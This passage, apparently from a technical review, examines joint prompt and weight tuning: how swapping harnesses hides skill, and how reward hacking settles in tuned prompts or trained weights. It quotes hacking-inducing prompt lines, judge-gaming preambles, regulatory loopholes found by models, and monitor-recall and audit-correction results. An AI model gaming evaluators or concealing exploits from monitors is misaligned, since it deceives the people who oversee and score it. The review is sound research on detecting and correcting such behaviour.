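SWE-Lego's score fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of the model's tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code because their context limits conflicted with its settings, but they worked after Thangarajah and colleagues adjusted the limits. Failures like these can look like a total loss of ability even when the model's skill is intact.

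Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, found a similar problem after changing a prompt. Their system reads about a planned product or policy change and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. With the prompt used in the real system, a tuned version of Qwen3-32B got 8 of 11 cases right (73%). With a generic prompt, it got none right. It answered with its own labels, such as "delay_release", but the scorer accepts only the five exact words.

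They separate the two causes with a simple identity:

accuracy = share of answers in the required format × accuracy among those answers

If only 20% of answers have the right format, accuracy can't exceed 20%, however good the model's judgement is. A swap test should therefore report both the share of answers in the right format and the accuracy among those answers. A low share points to a format problem, which a translation step or one more line in the prompt may fix.

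The swing from 0% to 73% comes from one model on 11 cases, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The generic prompt also hurt the untrained Qwen3-32B, although the tuned version did worst with it and best with its own prompt. On a larger set of 50 cases, the tuned model's accuracy rose from 62% to 78% when Khedar and colleagues added definitions of the five actions to the usual prompt. So the model could use a prompt other than the one it was trained with, as long as the format stayed clear.

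### Training with more than one partner

Varying the prompt during training, so that the weights can't rely on one wording, was not enough for Fast-Slow Training on CodeIO. The model trained with eight prompts at a time and still lost most of its gain without them. All eight came from the same search, which mostly makes small edits to earlier prompts, so they probably shared the instructions that the model came to rely on. Including the original prompt in every training batch might work better, but it would also give up some of the benefit of the tuned prompts.

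*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) shows another difficulty with training on several wordings of an instruction. Each wording produces its own gradient, the direction in which training would move each parameter. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings gave opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so they partly cancel out.

Sadrieh's remedy finds the majority direction for each parameter and averages only the updates that agree with it. If three wordings give updates of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.2, the ordinary average is +0.1, while the new rule gives +0.25. When training could change all of a model's weights, this nearly halved how much results on individual examples varied between wordings, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more wordings raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation. The experiments used different wordings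 of ordinary instructions, so it is unclear whether the method would help with harnesses that offer different tools.

Average scores can mislead in a swap test. In the same experiments, on average, 54% of the variation came from particular wordings suiting particular examples, not from some wordings being better overall. Two prompts can both score 70% and still succeed on quite different questions, so a team should also count how many tasks change from right to wrong after a swap.

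The wording of a training prompt can also affect a model's other abilities. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same task with 21 different prompt wordings. The models did about equally well on that task when each was tested with its own wording. But in one experiment with Llama-2-7b, performance on a previously learned task ranged from 65% below to 91% above the result for the original wording. They recommend choosing the wording under which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct outputs before training. This tended to protect other abilities, but they did not test the trained task with a different wording, so it may not reduce the model's dependence on its training prompt.

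Training across harnesses has also had mixed results. Nex-N1, which was trained on runs in several formats, gained more over its base model in Claude Code than in OpenHands, but only about eight points in each of the other two harnesses.

Thangarajah and colleagues tried to teach a model a skill that would carry over between harnesses. They trained it on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each began with a written plan, because they thought different planning habits cause much of the trouble with switching harnesses. The model improved by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, though with 500 tasks a gain of 1.6 points could easily be chance. They report larger gains of 7.0 points in mini-swe-agent and 3.4 in OpenCode, but those figures compare the trained model with a planning step to the untrained model without one. They acknowledge that they did not separate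 planning from other differences between the harnesses, such as tool-call format.

A more informative harness during training may help when tools change. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained agents on simulated household tasks and then changed how the tools worked. In the harder version, they merged 13 tools into five, so that a simple "go" command became one option of a general tool for handling containers. Agents trained in a minimal harness did well until this change and then got much worse. Agents trained in a harness that listed the valid tools at every step did better. The list was presumably still shown during the test, in the new format, which may explain part of the difference. It also came from the simulator's internal state, which real environments may not provide. Adding the richer harness only after training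 worked less well than using it throughout.

Another approach is to remove the need for the tuned prompt. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model without the prompt to imitate the same model with it. On HoVer, this moved some of the prompt's benefit into the weights. The model did better than with prompt search alone, but not nearly as well as with Fast-Slow Training.

Retuning the other part after each replacement may be simpler. When Tiwari and colleagues ran a new prompt search on weights from ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on HoVer-hard rose from 16.4% to 19.3%, close to the 21.2% of the jointly tuned pair. A new prompt search takes far less compute than retraining the model. But it maximises the same evaluator's score, so it can find a new exploit, and the team would need to repeat the independent check each time.

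## Do exploits end up in the prompt or in the weights?

Researchers have found exploits in tuned prompts and in trained weights, but nobody seems to have traced one through a system that tunes both. The location matters because a person can read a prompt and delete a line from it, but can't do that with weights.

### Measuring whether an exploit is written down

Biddulph and Carroll tested how often the text around a tuned model reveals its exploit. They used the three flawed rewards described earlier, which involved questions with misleading hints, users with delusional ideas, and word chains that the model had to criticise. They took two measurements on the prompts GEPA produced and on checkpoints saved during reinforcement learning.

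The hacking rate is the share of responses that hack, counting only test cases where hacking is possible. On a hinted question, a response counts as a hack if it gives the wrong answer that the hint suggests. With a delusional user who trusts AI, it counts if a judge model rates its agreement with the user at least six out of ten. In the word-chain task, it counts if it contains no unqualified criticism of the model's own chain.

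The other measure, hacking monitor recall, is the share of hacking responses for which GPT-5, acting as judge, finds the strategy stated in the system prompt (for GEPA) or in the model's written reasoning (for reinforcement learning). If a system hacks in 80 of 100 cases and the judge finds the strategy stated in 60 of those 80, the hacking rate is 80% and the recall is 75%. The text has to express an intention to hack, so reasoning that simply drifts towards the hinted answer doesn't count.

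Two people labelled 120 of the cases the judges had decided, without seeing the verdicts. The judges agreed with their labels 88% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time.

### Reading the prompt and reading the reasoning

The highest-scoring prompt for each task (and for each of six kinds of hint) caused hacking almost every time it was possible:

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
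|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts are blunt. The word-chain prompt tells the model never to "express doubt about your own answer". Where the hint was a black square beside an answer, the prompt tells the model to pick the marked option because this rule "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text", and to answer normally if there is no square. The rewards are close to what this policy would earn. A model that takes every hint and gets 78% of the other questions right has a true reward of 0.39, because the half of the questions with hints contributes nothing.

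In all three tasks, when a system hacked often, the hacking strategy was more likely to appear in a GEPA prompt than in a trained model's reasoning. The gap was widest for word chains, where, at hacking rates above 60%, the judge found the strategy in the reasoning for only 1% of hacks. The judge found it in the prompt for 93% of hacks when Biddulph and Carroll had asked the prompt-writing model to look for exploits, and for 32% when they had not.

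With delusional users, the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. For trained models with hacking rates of 80% or more, GPT-5 found the strategy in the reasoning for 45% of hacks. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it for about 75%. Across all the tasks, the two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples they both read, but on only 4% of the prompts. Reasoning is often ambiguous. In one case, the model wrote down which answer the user favored, added "I need to make sure I understand why", and gave that answer without saying that the user's opinion was the reason.

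The study's design favors prompts in some ways, because Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning. For exploits that require reasoning, such as many in coding tasks, they expect prompts and written reasoning to reveal the exploit about equally well.

Most of the GEPA runs included the request to look for exploits. On hinted questions, the request made almost no difference to how often the prompts stated the hack. But in each of the other two tasks, only one GEPA run without the request reached a hacking rate above 60%, so the evidence about ordinary prompt search in those tasks comes from two runs. All the results come from one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

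A prompt can also describe a hack that the model doesn't carry out. The judge flagged 30 of the 56 prompts for hinted questions that caused little hacking. Most of those 30 told the model to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and the model often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll tested one such prompt without the user's instruction, the average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

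In joint tuning, weight training could therefore activate an instruction that the original model ignored, raising the hacking rate without any change to the prompt. This is an inference, but it means a team can't dismiss a suspicious line just because it had no effect when the prompt search first added it.

### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

Prompt sanitisation means removing the instructions that cause hacking and keeping the rest. Biddulph and Carroll asked Gemini 3 Pro to do this for each tuned prompt, given a description of the hack. The proxy reward fell, as expected when part of the score came from the hack, but the true reward rose and the model hacked less.

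For word chains, they also report what happened when the editing model got only a generic request to remove anything that exploits a flaw in the evaluation:

| Word chains | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompt | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised, with the hack described | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitised, with the generic request | 0.41 | 43% |

In the other two tasks, the generic request worked about as well as the specific one. It failed here because the editing model had not been shown that every user asks for criticism of the chain, so an instruction to leave criticism out looked harmless. Showing the editing model a few sample tasks would probably help.

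Even when the editor was given a description of the hack, sanitising the prompt only roughly halved hacking on word chains. Some cues encourage hacking indirectly. One prompt called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and this alone made it copy the script's answer more often. Another recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience. In one published word-chain example, the editor removed a template for empty self-approval but kept a response format with no place for criticism.

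The gains that survive sanitising also need checking. One cleaned prompt for hinted questions contained only the required answer format. A cleaned prompt for delusional users told the model to show empathy, state that there is no evidence, explain the psychology and recommend professional help. These instructions nearly match the criteria used to score the study's "true" reward, so the prompt may partly be fitting a checklist. Biddulph and Carroll write that always following these criteria would be undesirable in practice.

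Long prompts are harder to check, but removing the instructions that contributed nothing to the score could cut them to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward. The hack was stated as often in the shortened prompts as in the originals.

### Exploits that are hard to see in a prompt

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the production system behind the case of copied vocabulary mentioned at the start. An agent checked documents for violations and explained its findings, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. A language model rewriting the agent's prompt made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. This raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing precision. Nothing had directed the rewriting model to the judge's preference for these terms.

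This exploit is entirely in the prompt, where anyone can read it. But a preamble with standard terms looks like a house-style rule, and a reader would have to know what the judge scores too highly to recognise it as an exploit.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Wahi used sets of 9 to 100 cases, ran each test once and gave no figures for precision. The 23.1% rate suggests 3 cases out of 13, but 80.0% can't come from 13 cases, so the two rates may not cover the same cases.

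Two other incidents left less evidence in the prompt text. In one, a loop was tuning a judge's prompt to match reference scores, and a rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the harness silently gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the broken prompt.

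In the other incident, a data fault had mislabelled some documents, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The prompt writer responded by deleting the tax rules. The new prompt contained nothing suspicious, so a reviewer could have found the problem only by comparing it with an earlier version.

### Loopholes found by training and by prompting

Training the weights may turn up exploits that prompting misses. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Biddulph and Carroll also used, proposed plans, and a simulator scored the results. In the airline setting, the trained model recommended buying a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond the real destination and skipping the last flight. It also advised travellers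 to take only hand luggage and leave their frequent-flyer account off the booking.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of model runs. The real rules had loopholes that regulators or companies later closed. In the other settings, the researchers planted the loopholes, first in realistic institutions and then in fictional versions of them.

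| | Real rules | Realistic, planted | Fictional, planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes only on the real rules. There, 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole, compared with 79% to 84% for the other methods, so its lead did not come just from guessing more widely. On the fictional rules, best-of-n and evolutionary search both found more loopholes than reinforcement learning did. The 25-fold gap mentioned earlier is in score, not in the number of loopholes found.

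The experiment also differs from tuning against a fixed evaluator because, during reinforcement learning and repeated prompting, the system added a rule to close each loophole the model found. The results for these two methods partly measure how well they keep finding new loopholes. Best-of-n drew all its plans in a single pass, without added rules. Repeated prompting changed the prompt only by adding the new rules and did not build up advice as GEPA does, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better prompt search would have matched reinforcement learning.

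The weights seem to encode something more general than a list of tricks for particular rules. Models trained only on the real rules also found loopholes in the planted settings, and the best checkpoint beat direct training on those settings by more than 15 percentage points, though picking the best checkpoint inflates that margin. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative, so asking a trained model about its exploits is a poor substitute for reading a prompt.

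### Movement between prompt and weights

A swap test can locate an exploit in a jointly tuned pair if it records hacking rates, measured by an independent evaluator, as well as scores. In these invented results, the original pair hacks 5% of the time:

| Location of the exploit | Only prompt new | Only weights new | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Weights | 5% | 90% | 90% |
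| Both, and either is enough | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Only the combination | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Restoring the old prompt nearly ends the hacking if the exploit is in the prompt or needs both the new prompt and the new weights. If the new weights are enough to cause the hacking, restoring or sanitising the prompt does very little. Researchers have observed exploits in prompts and in weights when they tuned one part at a time. Nobody seems to have documented the cases in the last two rows in a jointly tuned system.

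The direct evidence that exploits can move from the weights to the prompt comes from the earlier experiment in which Biddulph and Carroll showed the prompt writer a trained model's responses. The final proxy reward rose by 0.18 on word chains, but the changes on the other two tasks were too small to distinguish from chance. Biddulph and Carroll also told the prompt writer to imitate the trained model, so exploits might transfer less in an ordinary joint system.

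Where an exploit ends up may depend on whether the prompt that invites it is present during weight training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models were trained with an extra instruction that pointed them to a loophole in a test. They hacked nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost stopped when the instruction was removed at test time. The models had apparently learned to hack when the prompt invited it, and not in general.

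Fast-Slow Training and WHALE also train the weights with the current prompt or harness in place, so an exploit that starts in the prompt could continue to depend on it. In that case, sanitising would work well even after joint tuning. But these systems keep changing the prompt, and a model that repeats the same exploit under many prompts may come to depend less on any one of them.

The risk is greater when a team trains a model on outputs from a tuned prompt but leaves the prompt out. Tiwari and colleagues used this kind of method to move some of a prompt's benefit into the weights. The method doesn't separate useful behavior from exploits, so it would probably move both. Moving exploits into the weights is the last step in the chain Wahi describes, from prompt to selected outputs to weights, and it remains untested.

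### How common an exploit has to be

An exploit in the prompt doesn't need to appear often for weight training to pick it up. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Some of the judges accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which of these the model would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

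exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of responses in each training step (here 256), p is the share of the starting model's responses that use the exploit, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the first exploit in only six of the 12. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

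The untrained model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, far too rarely to start the process. Lyu and colleagues made them more common by fine-tuning the model on examples. A prompt could plausibly do the same. If it raised one exploit to 3% of responses and the judge accepted it 60% of the time, the exposure would be 256 × 0.03 × 0.6, or 4.6. That is above the lowest exposure at which exploits took hold, but the researchers did not test prompts, so this is an inference from their result.

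Models learned exploits only on problems that the starting model rarely solved. An exploit on one of these problems is often the only rewarded attempt in its group. Under GRPO's formula, a single success among eight attempts gets credit of about +2.6, while each success gets about +0.4 when seven of the eight succeed. Joint tuning on difficult tasks may therefore be especially likely to train an exploit into the weights.

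A prompt that makes the model hack almost every time could change the weights less. At a hacking rate of 98%, about 85% of groups of eight would contain only hacks. If the evaluator rewarded them all, every attempt in those groups would get the same credit, so the groups would provide no training signal for the weights. Fast-Slow Training is partly an exception because its groups mix attempts made under several prompts.

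### When the prompt looks clean

If the weights do learn the exploit, its description could disappear from the prompt, because the instruction no longer raises the score once the model hacks without it. Biddulph and Carroll saw a related effect in an early version of the word-chain task. The untrained model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the tuned prompts didn't need to discourage self-criticism. A team that uses joint tuning should keep and read the earlier prompts, and test the final weights with the original prompt.

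*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows more directly that models can learn to hack even when the prompt contains no exploits. In one set of experiments, the system prompt described three ways to cheat on coding tasks. In another, the prompt did not mention cheating, but the models had learned about the test environment from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning. All four models learned to hack in both sets. Some prompts described the exploits in order to forbid them, which delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Deleting an exploit from a prompt may therefore be safer than leaving it in with a warning.

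Removing an exploit from the weights takes more preparation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that confines hacking to an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, which developers can remove after training. This reduced hacking and kept the improvements on the intended tasks. Penalising or discarding the hacks that a monitor caught still left high rates of hacks that the monitor missed. But developers have to set up the adapter before training, so the method can't remove an exploit that a model has already learned in its ordinary weights.

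## Can the evaluator's own scores reveal the failure?

The evaluator's scores can help reveal that a prompt and a model depend on each other, as in a swap test, but scores alone can't reveal that the pair is exploiting the evaluator. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this limitation for weight training against a fixed verifier, and the core of the proof also applies to joint tuning. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on the results of an automatic check.

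Their model divides responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses, and assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let p be the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q), but training maximises only p.

### When accepted errors take a growing share

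Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 20% of those are wrong, so 48% of all responses are correct. After some training, it accepts 70%, but this higher score doesn't show whether the model has improved. If 25% of the accepted responses are now wrong, 52.5% of all responses are correct and the model has improved. If 40% are wrong, only 42% of all responses are correct and the model has got worse.

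To find out when q rises, Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth climb in which the weights always move in the direction that raises p fastest. Each group of responses also has its own direction, s, in which the logarithm of its total probability rises fastest. With G for correct responses, H for accepted errors (hacks) and N for rejected responses, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

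The dot product is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other.

Moya and colleagues call the dot product "correctness-to-hack leakage". It is positive when learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes the model prefer accepted errors to correct responses. Suppose a judge rejects short answers, correct answers tend to be medium length, and accepted errors are long and padded. Learning to write longer answers then favors correct answers over rejected ones, but it favors the padded errors even more. Leakage is negative when the model learns something, such as careful checking, that separates correct responses from both rejected and accepted errors.

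The other term, q‖s_H − s_G‖², is the "hack bias", which is never negative. Accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the update favors them more as they become more common. The term's size also depends on how differently correct responses and accepted errors react to a change in the weights. If they react identically, both terms are zero and q does not change.

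In the simplest case, each group contains one response, and training can adjust each response's probability separately. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so q grows if it is above one half. The more common of the two accepted responses gains on the other, although both earn the same reward.

A larger simulation had eight prompts with 48 possible responses each, and the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of the responses. The initial leakage was −1 and the initial hack bias was 4q, which puts the threshold at 25%. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose along with the score. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell. When 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

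Moya and colleagues then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Correctness soon began to fall when leakage was +1 but kept rising when it was −3. The outcome therefore depends on what the model learns by avoiding rejection as well as on how many errors the verifier accepts. The condition applies only to the current weights, and both terms can change as training continues.

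### Two worlds with the same training record

Suppose a model writes programs that sort a list of surnames. Program A files "de Vries" under D, and program B files it under V. None of the tests includes such a name, so both programs pass. At the start of training, 40% of the programs the model writes are A, 40% are B, and 20% fail the tests. By the end, these shares are 30%, 65% and 5%.

The pass rate has risen from 80% to 95%. Whether the model has improved depends on what the client wants:

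| The client wants | Correct programs | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| "de Vries" under D | 40% → 30% | 40% → 65% |
| "de Vries" under V | 40% → 65% | 40% → 30% |
| Either | 80% → 95% | 0% → 0% |

The training record is the same in all three cases. Each run starts with the same weights and, given the same random choices, produces the same first programs. The verifier returns the same results, so the training program makes the same update, and this repeats at every step. Moya and colleagues allow the record to include every prompt, response, score, weight and gradient, and any extra queries to the verifier. None of these depends on what the client wants.

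They draw three conclusions from this argument, each about monitors or controllers that use only the training record:

- **Detection.** No monitor can tell a client who accepts either order from one who wants D. It must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. If it acts partly at random, it raises false alarms exactly as often as it detects real errors.
- **Identification.** Even if the monitor knows that one of the two programs is wrong, it can't tell which. Whatever rule it follows, it will mislabel a given program at least half the time for one of the two clients.
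- **Selective control.** No correction to training can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking fewer correct responses. Making program B rarer removes errors if the client wants D, but removes correct programs if the client wants V.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had used a similar argument in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They paired each possible world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same. An agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to a fixed total, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Moya and colleagues allow less uncertainty because their verifier accepts every correct response, so any rejected response must be wrong, but the same problem remains among the accepted responses.

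Penalties computed from the same record don't avoid the problem. A penalty on KL divergence, for example, pulls the model back whether or not its movement was an improvement. Moya and colleagues also tested a penalty on the steepness of the reward, using two opposite definitions of which accepted responses were correct. Changing the penalty only changed the definition under which updates helped. With no penalty, every recorded update reduced errors and preserved correct responses under the first definition, and none did under the second. With the strongest penalty, none did under the first, and just under a quarter did under the second.

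These theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but not a monitor that works well on a particular task because it has other knowledge of what a correct response looks like. Anyone who has read the client's style guide can tell which sorting program is wrong. Similarly, a person who sees a lone "{" in the training record as the answer to a mathematics problem can tell, using knowledge from outside the record, that the judge should have rejected it.

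An engineer who sees a sudden jump in the evaluator's score still has to read the responses to find out what caused it. The jump may look suspicious if it is faster than such models usually improve, but a model that has just learned the required answer format can produce the same jump.

### A model that learned to copy the hint

Moya and colleagues tested the growth of accepted errors in a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each with two digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 1 1 2 1 2 2 becomes 12 12 21 12 21 21. An answer was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two.

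Every prompt also contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, such as 22 11 11 21 21 21, so a model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers with a wrong last digit. After this training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of its answers to test prompts, and 30.5% were correct.

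They then trained the model with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each. Averaged over five runs, acceptance rose to 99.4%, so training looked almost perfect from the verifier's scores alone, but correctness fell to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. With a different starting mixture, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

A theory of random verifier errors would have predicted the opposite. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study verifiers that make mistakes by chance. They use a measure called Youden's J:

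J = share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

In the theoretical model, wrong responses die out whenever J is above zero, and a lower J only slows this. At the start of the digit experiment, the verifier accepted every correct answer and about 56% of the wrong ones, so J was about 0.44, yet wrong answers became more common.

The difference is that Rad and colleagues assume every wrong response has the same chance of passing. Wrong responses then earn less than correct ones on average, and training moves the model away from them. In the digit task, a copied hint always passes, so it earns as much as a correct answer, and the model can learn to produce it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that neither J nor the overall error rate predicts the damage from systematic errors well. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers*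 and similarly concluded that what matters most is whether the model can find and reproduce an error that the evaluator accepts.

### When flawed tests do little damage

Errors that the evaluator accepts do not always spread. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a common benchmark. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, as the reward. The other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead.

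About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra tests. This share barely changed over 400 training steps, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On new tasks, the two groups' scores on the extra tests differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models either, although Zhang could easily have missed a modest rise for one of them.

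The growth condition suggests a possible explanation. Zhang describes the accepted wrong programs as honest attempts with mistakes, and on the task that produced the most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Training that makes such attempts more likely probably makes correct programs more likely too. In the notation of Moya and colleagues, s_H and s_G would be close, so both terms of the condition would be small. Copying a hint is a single, simple behavior, unlike working out the answer, so in that case the two directions are probably much further apart. Nobody has measured these directions in Zhang's models, though, and larger models or longer training might give different results.

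### Correcting the training with audits

Since the training record can't show which accepted responses are wrong, Moya and colleagues add information from outside it. An audit takes an accepted response and reveals whether it is really correct. Their method, projected audit correction, uses the results to adjust each weight update:

1. Generate a batch of responses, score them with the verifier and work out the ordinary update.
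2. Audit some of the accepted responses, chosen at random.
3. From the errors found, estimate h, the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. If the audit covers a quarter of accepted responses, each error it finds counts four times, to stand in for those it missed.
4. Estimate g, the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and remove the part of h that lies along it.
5. Subtract a multiple, λ, of what remains from the ordinary update.

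In symbols, the correction is

−λ(h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g)

Step 4, the projection, is meant to keep the correction from slowing the growth in acceptance. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so if acceptance grows at the same rate as before and accepted errors grow more slowly, correct responses must grow faster by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two weights, g is (2, 0), h is (1, 1) and λ is 3. Removing the part of h that lies along g leaves (0, 1). The table gives the initial rates of change, in arbitrary units:

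| | Weight update | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (2, 0) | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Correction without projection | (−1, −3) | −2 | −4 | +2 |
| Correction with projection | (2, −3) | +4 | −1 | +5 |

Without projection, the correction removes errors faster but adds no more correct responses than ordinary training would. With projection, acceptance grows as fast as before, and the correction turns some errors into correct responses. Here errors fall only if λ is above 2, and a smaller λ would only slow their rise. If h pointed in exactly the same direction as g, the projection would leave nothing and the correction would have no effect.

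The theorem behind the method guarantees that errors fall and correct responses rise if the correction is strong enough and the audits cover every accepted error the model can currently produce. If these conditions continue to hold throughout training, along with a minimum strength for the correction, there is also a limit on the share of accepted responses that are wrong at time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

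D is the greatest pressure towards errors from the verifier's rewards, and κ describes how effective the correction is. The influence of the starting share q(0) fades with time, but the pressure from the verifier can leave some errors behind. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound settles at 5%.

In the digit task, the correction prevented the collapse. The table shows the averages after 20 rounds, starting from 30.5% correct:

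| | Audits per run | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, every accepted response audited | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Each final test used 128 answers per run, so the two-point difference between full and partial auditing is only two or three answers per run. Similar runs varied by about as much. Auditing half of the accepted responses gave 93.9%, slightly less than auditing a quarter, which also suggests that these differences are mostly chance.

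The projection made less difference than the audits. Without it, correctness was 98.4% under full auditing and 96.1% under quarter auditing, both slightly higher than with it. The projection helped early in training. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

With full auditing, there also seems to be little reason to keep the flawed reward. Subtracting h exactly once from g gives the direction that raises the probability of correct responses fastest, which is the same as rewarding only correct responses. Moya and colleagues didn't compare against that simpler method. The quarter-audit result is more useful in practice, because a team may be able to check some responses carefully but not all of them.

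### How far the results reach

The impossibility results hold for any type of model or training algorithm, as long as nothing in the procedure uses the true answers. The growth condition and the guarantee for the correction are narrower because they assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training estimates gradients from a few responses and takes larger steps. The growth condition also doesn't account for how GRPO rescales rewards within each group. The digit experiment used GRPO and still followed the predicted pattern, but it covered only one task and one small model. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap in this research to be the lack of a theory of how exploitable errors grow under GRPO-style training.

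The starting point also made the collapse more likely. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints, every prompt offered one, and more than half of the model's accepted answers were already wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a rare exploit gets started. *Countdown-Code* gives some evidence that a small share of hacking examples can be enough, depending on the model. About 1% of the examples used for initial training contained hacking. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four hacked little or not at all.

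The audits in the digit task were always right, because a program could compute the answer. Zhang's results show how hard it can be to audit ordinary code correctly. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, a detailed review confirmed only 48% as wrong. The other failures mostly came from faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. A team that used those extra tests as its audit would have penalised many acceptable programs. The guarantee doesn't cover systematic mistakes of this kind, or any type of response that the auditors never select.

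A quarter of accepted responses may not be enough for other errors either. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which training alternated between a flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every ten steps was enough when the flaw would otherwise have stalled progress. When the flaw would have caused a collapse, training needed the perfect verifier every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the feature the flawed verifier rewarded.

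### What changes when the prompt is tuned too

The argument about two worlds also applies to joint tuning. If the prompt search uses only prompts, outputs and the evaluator's scores, it makes the same choices whichever accepted responses are correct. A second optimiser adds more of this data but no information about correctness. Swap tests and held-out inputs don't add any either if the tuning evaluator scores them.

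Many prompt searches, however, use more than scores. The language model that writes new prompts contains information about what a good answer looks like, which the theorems don't cover. But the search keeps whichever prompt scores highest, so this information helps only if the prompt writer or a reviewer uses it. Written feedback can also add information if it comes from a person or a reliable reference solution, but not if it is just an error message from the same incomplete tests.

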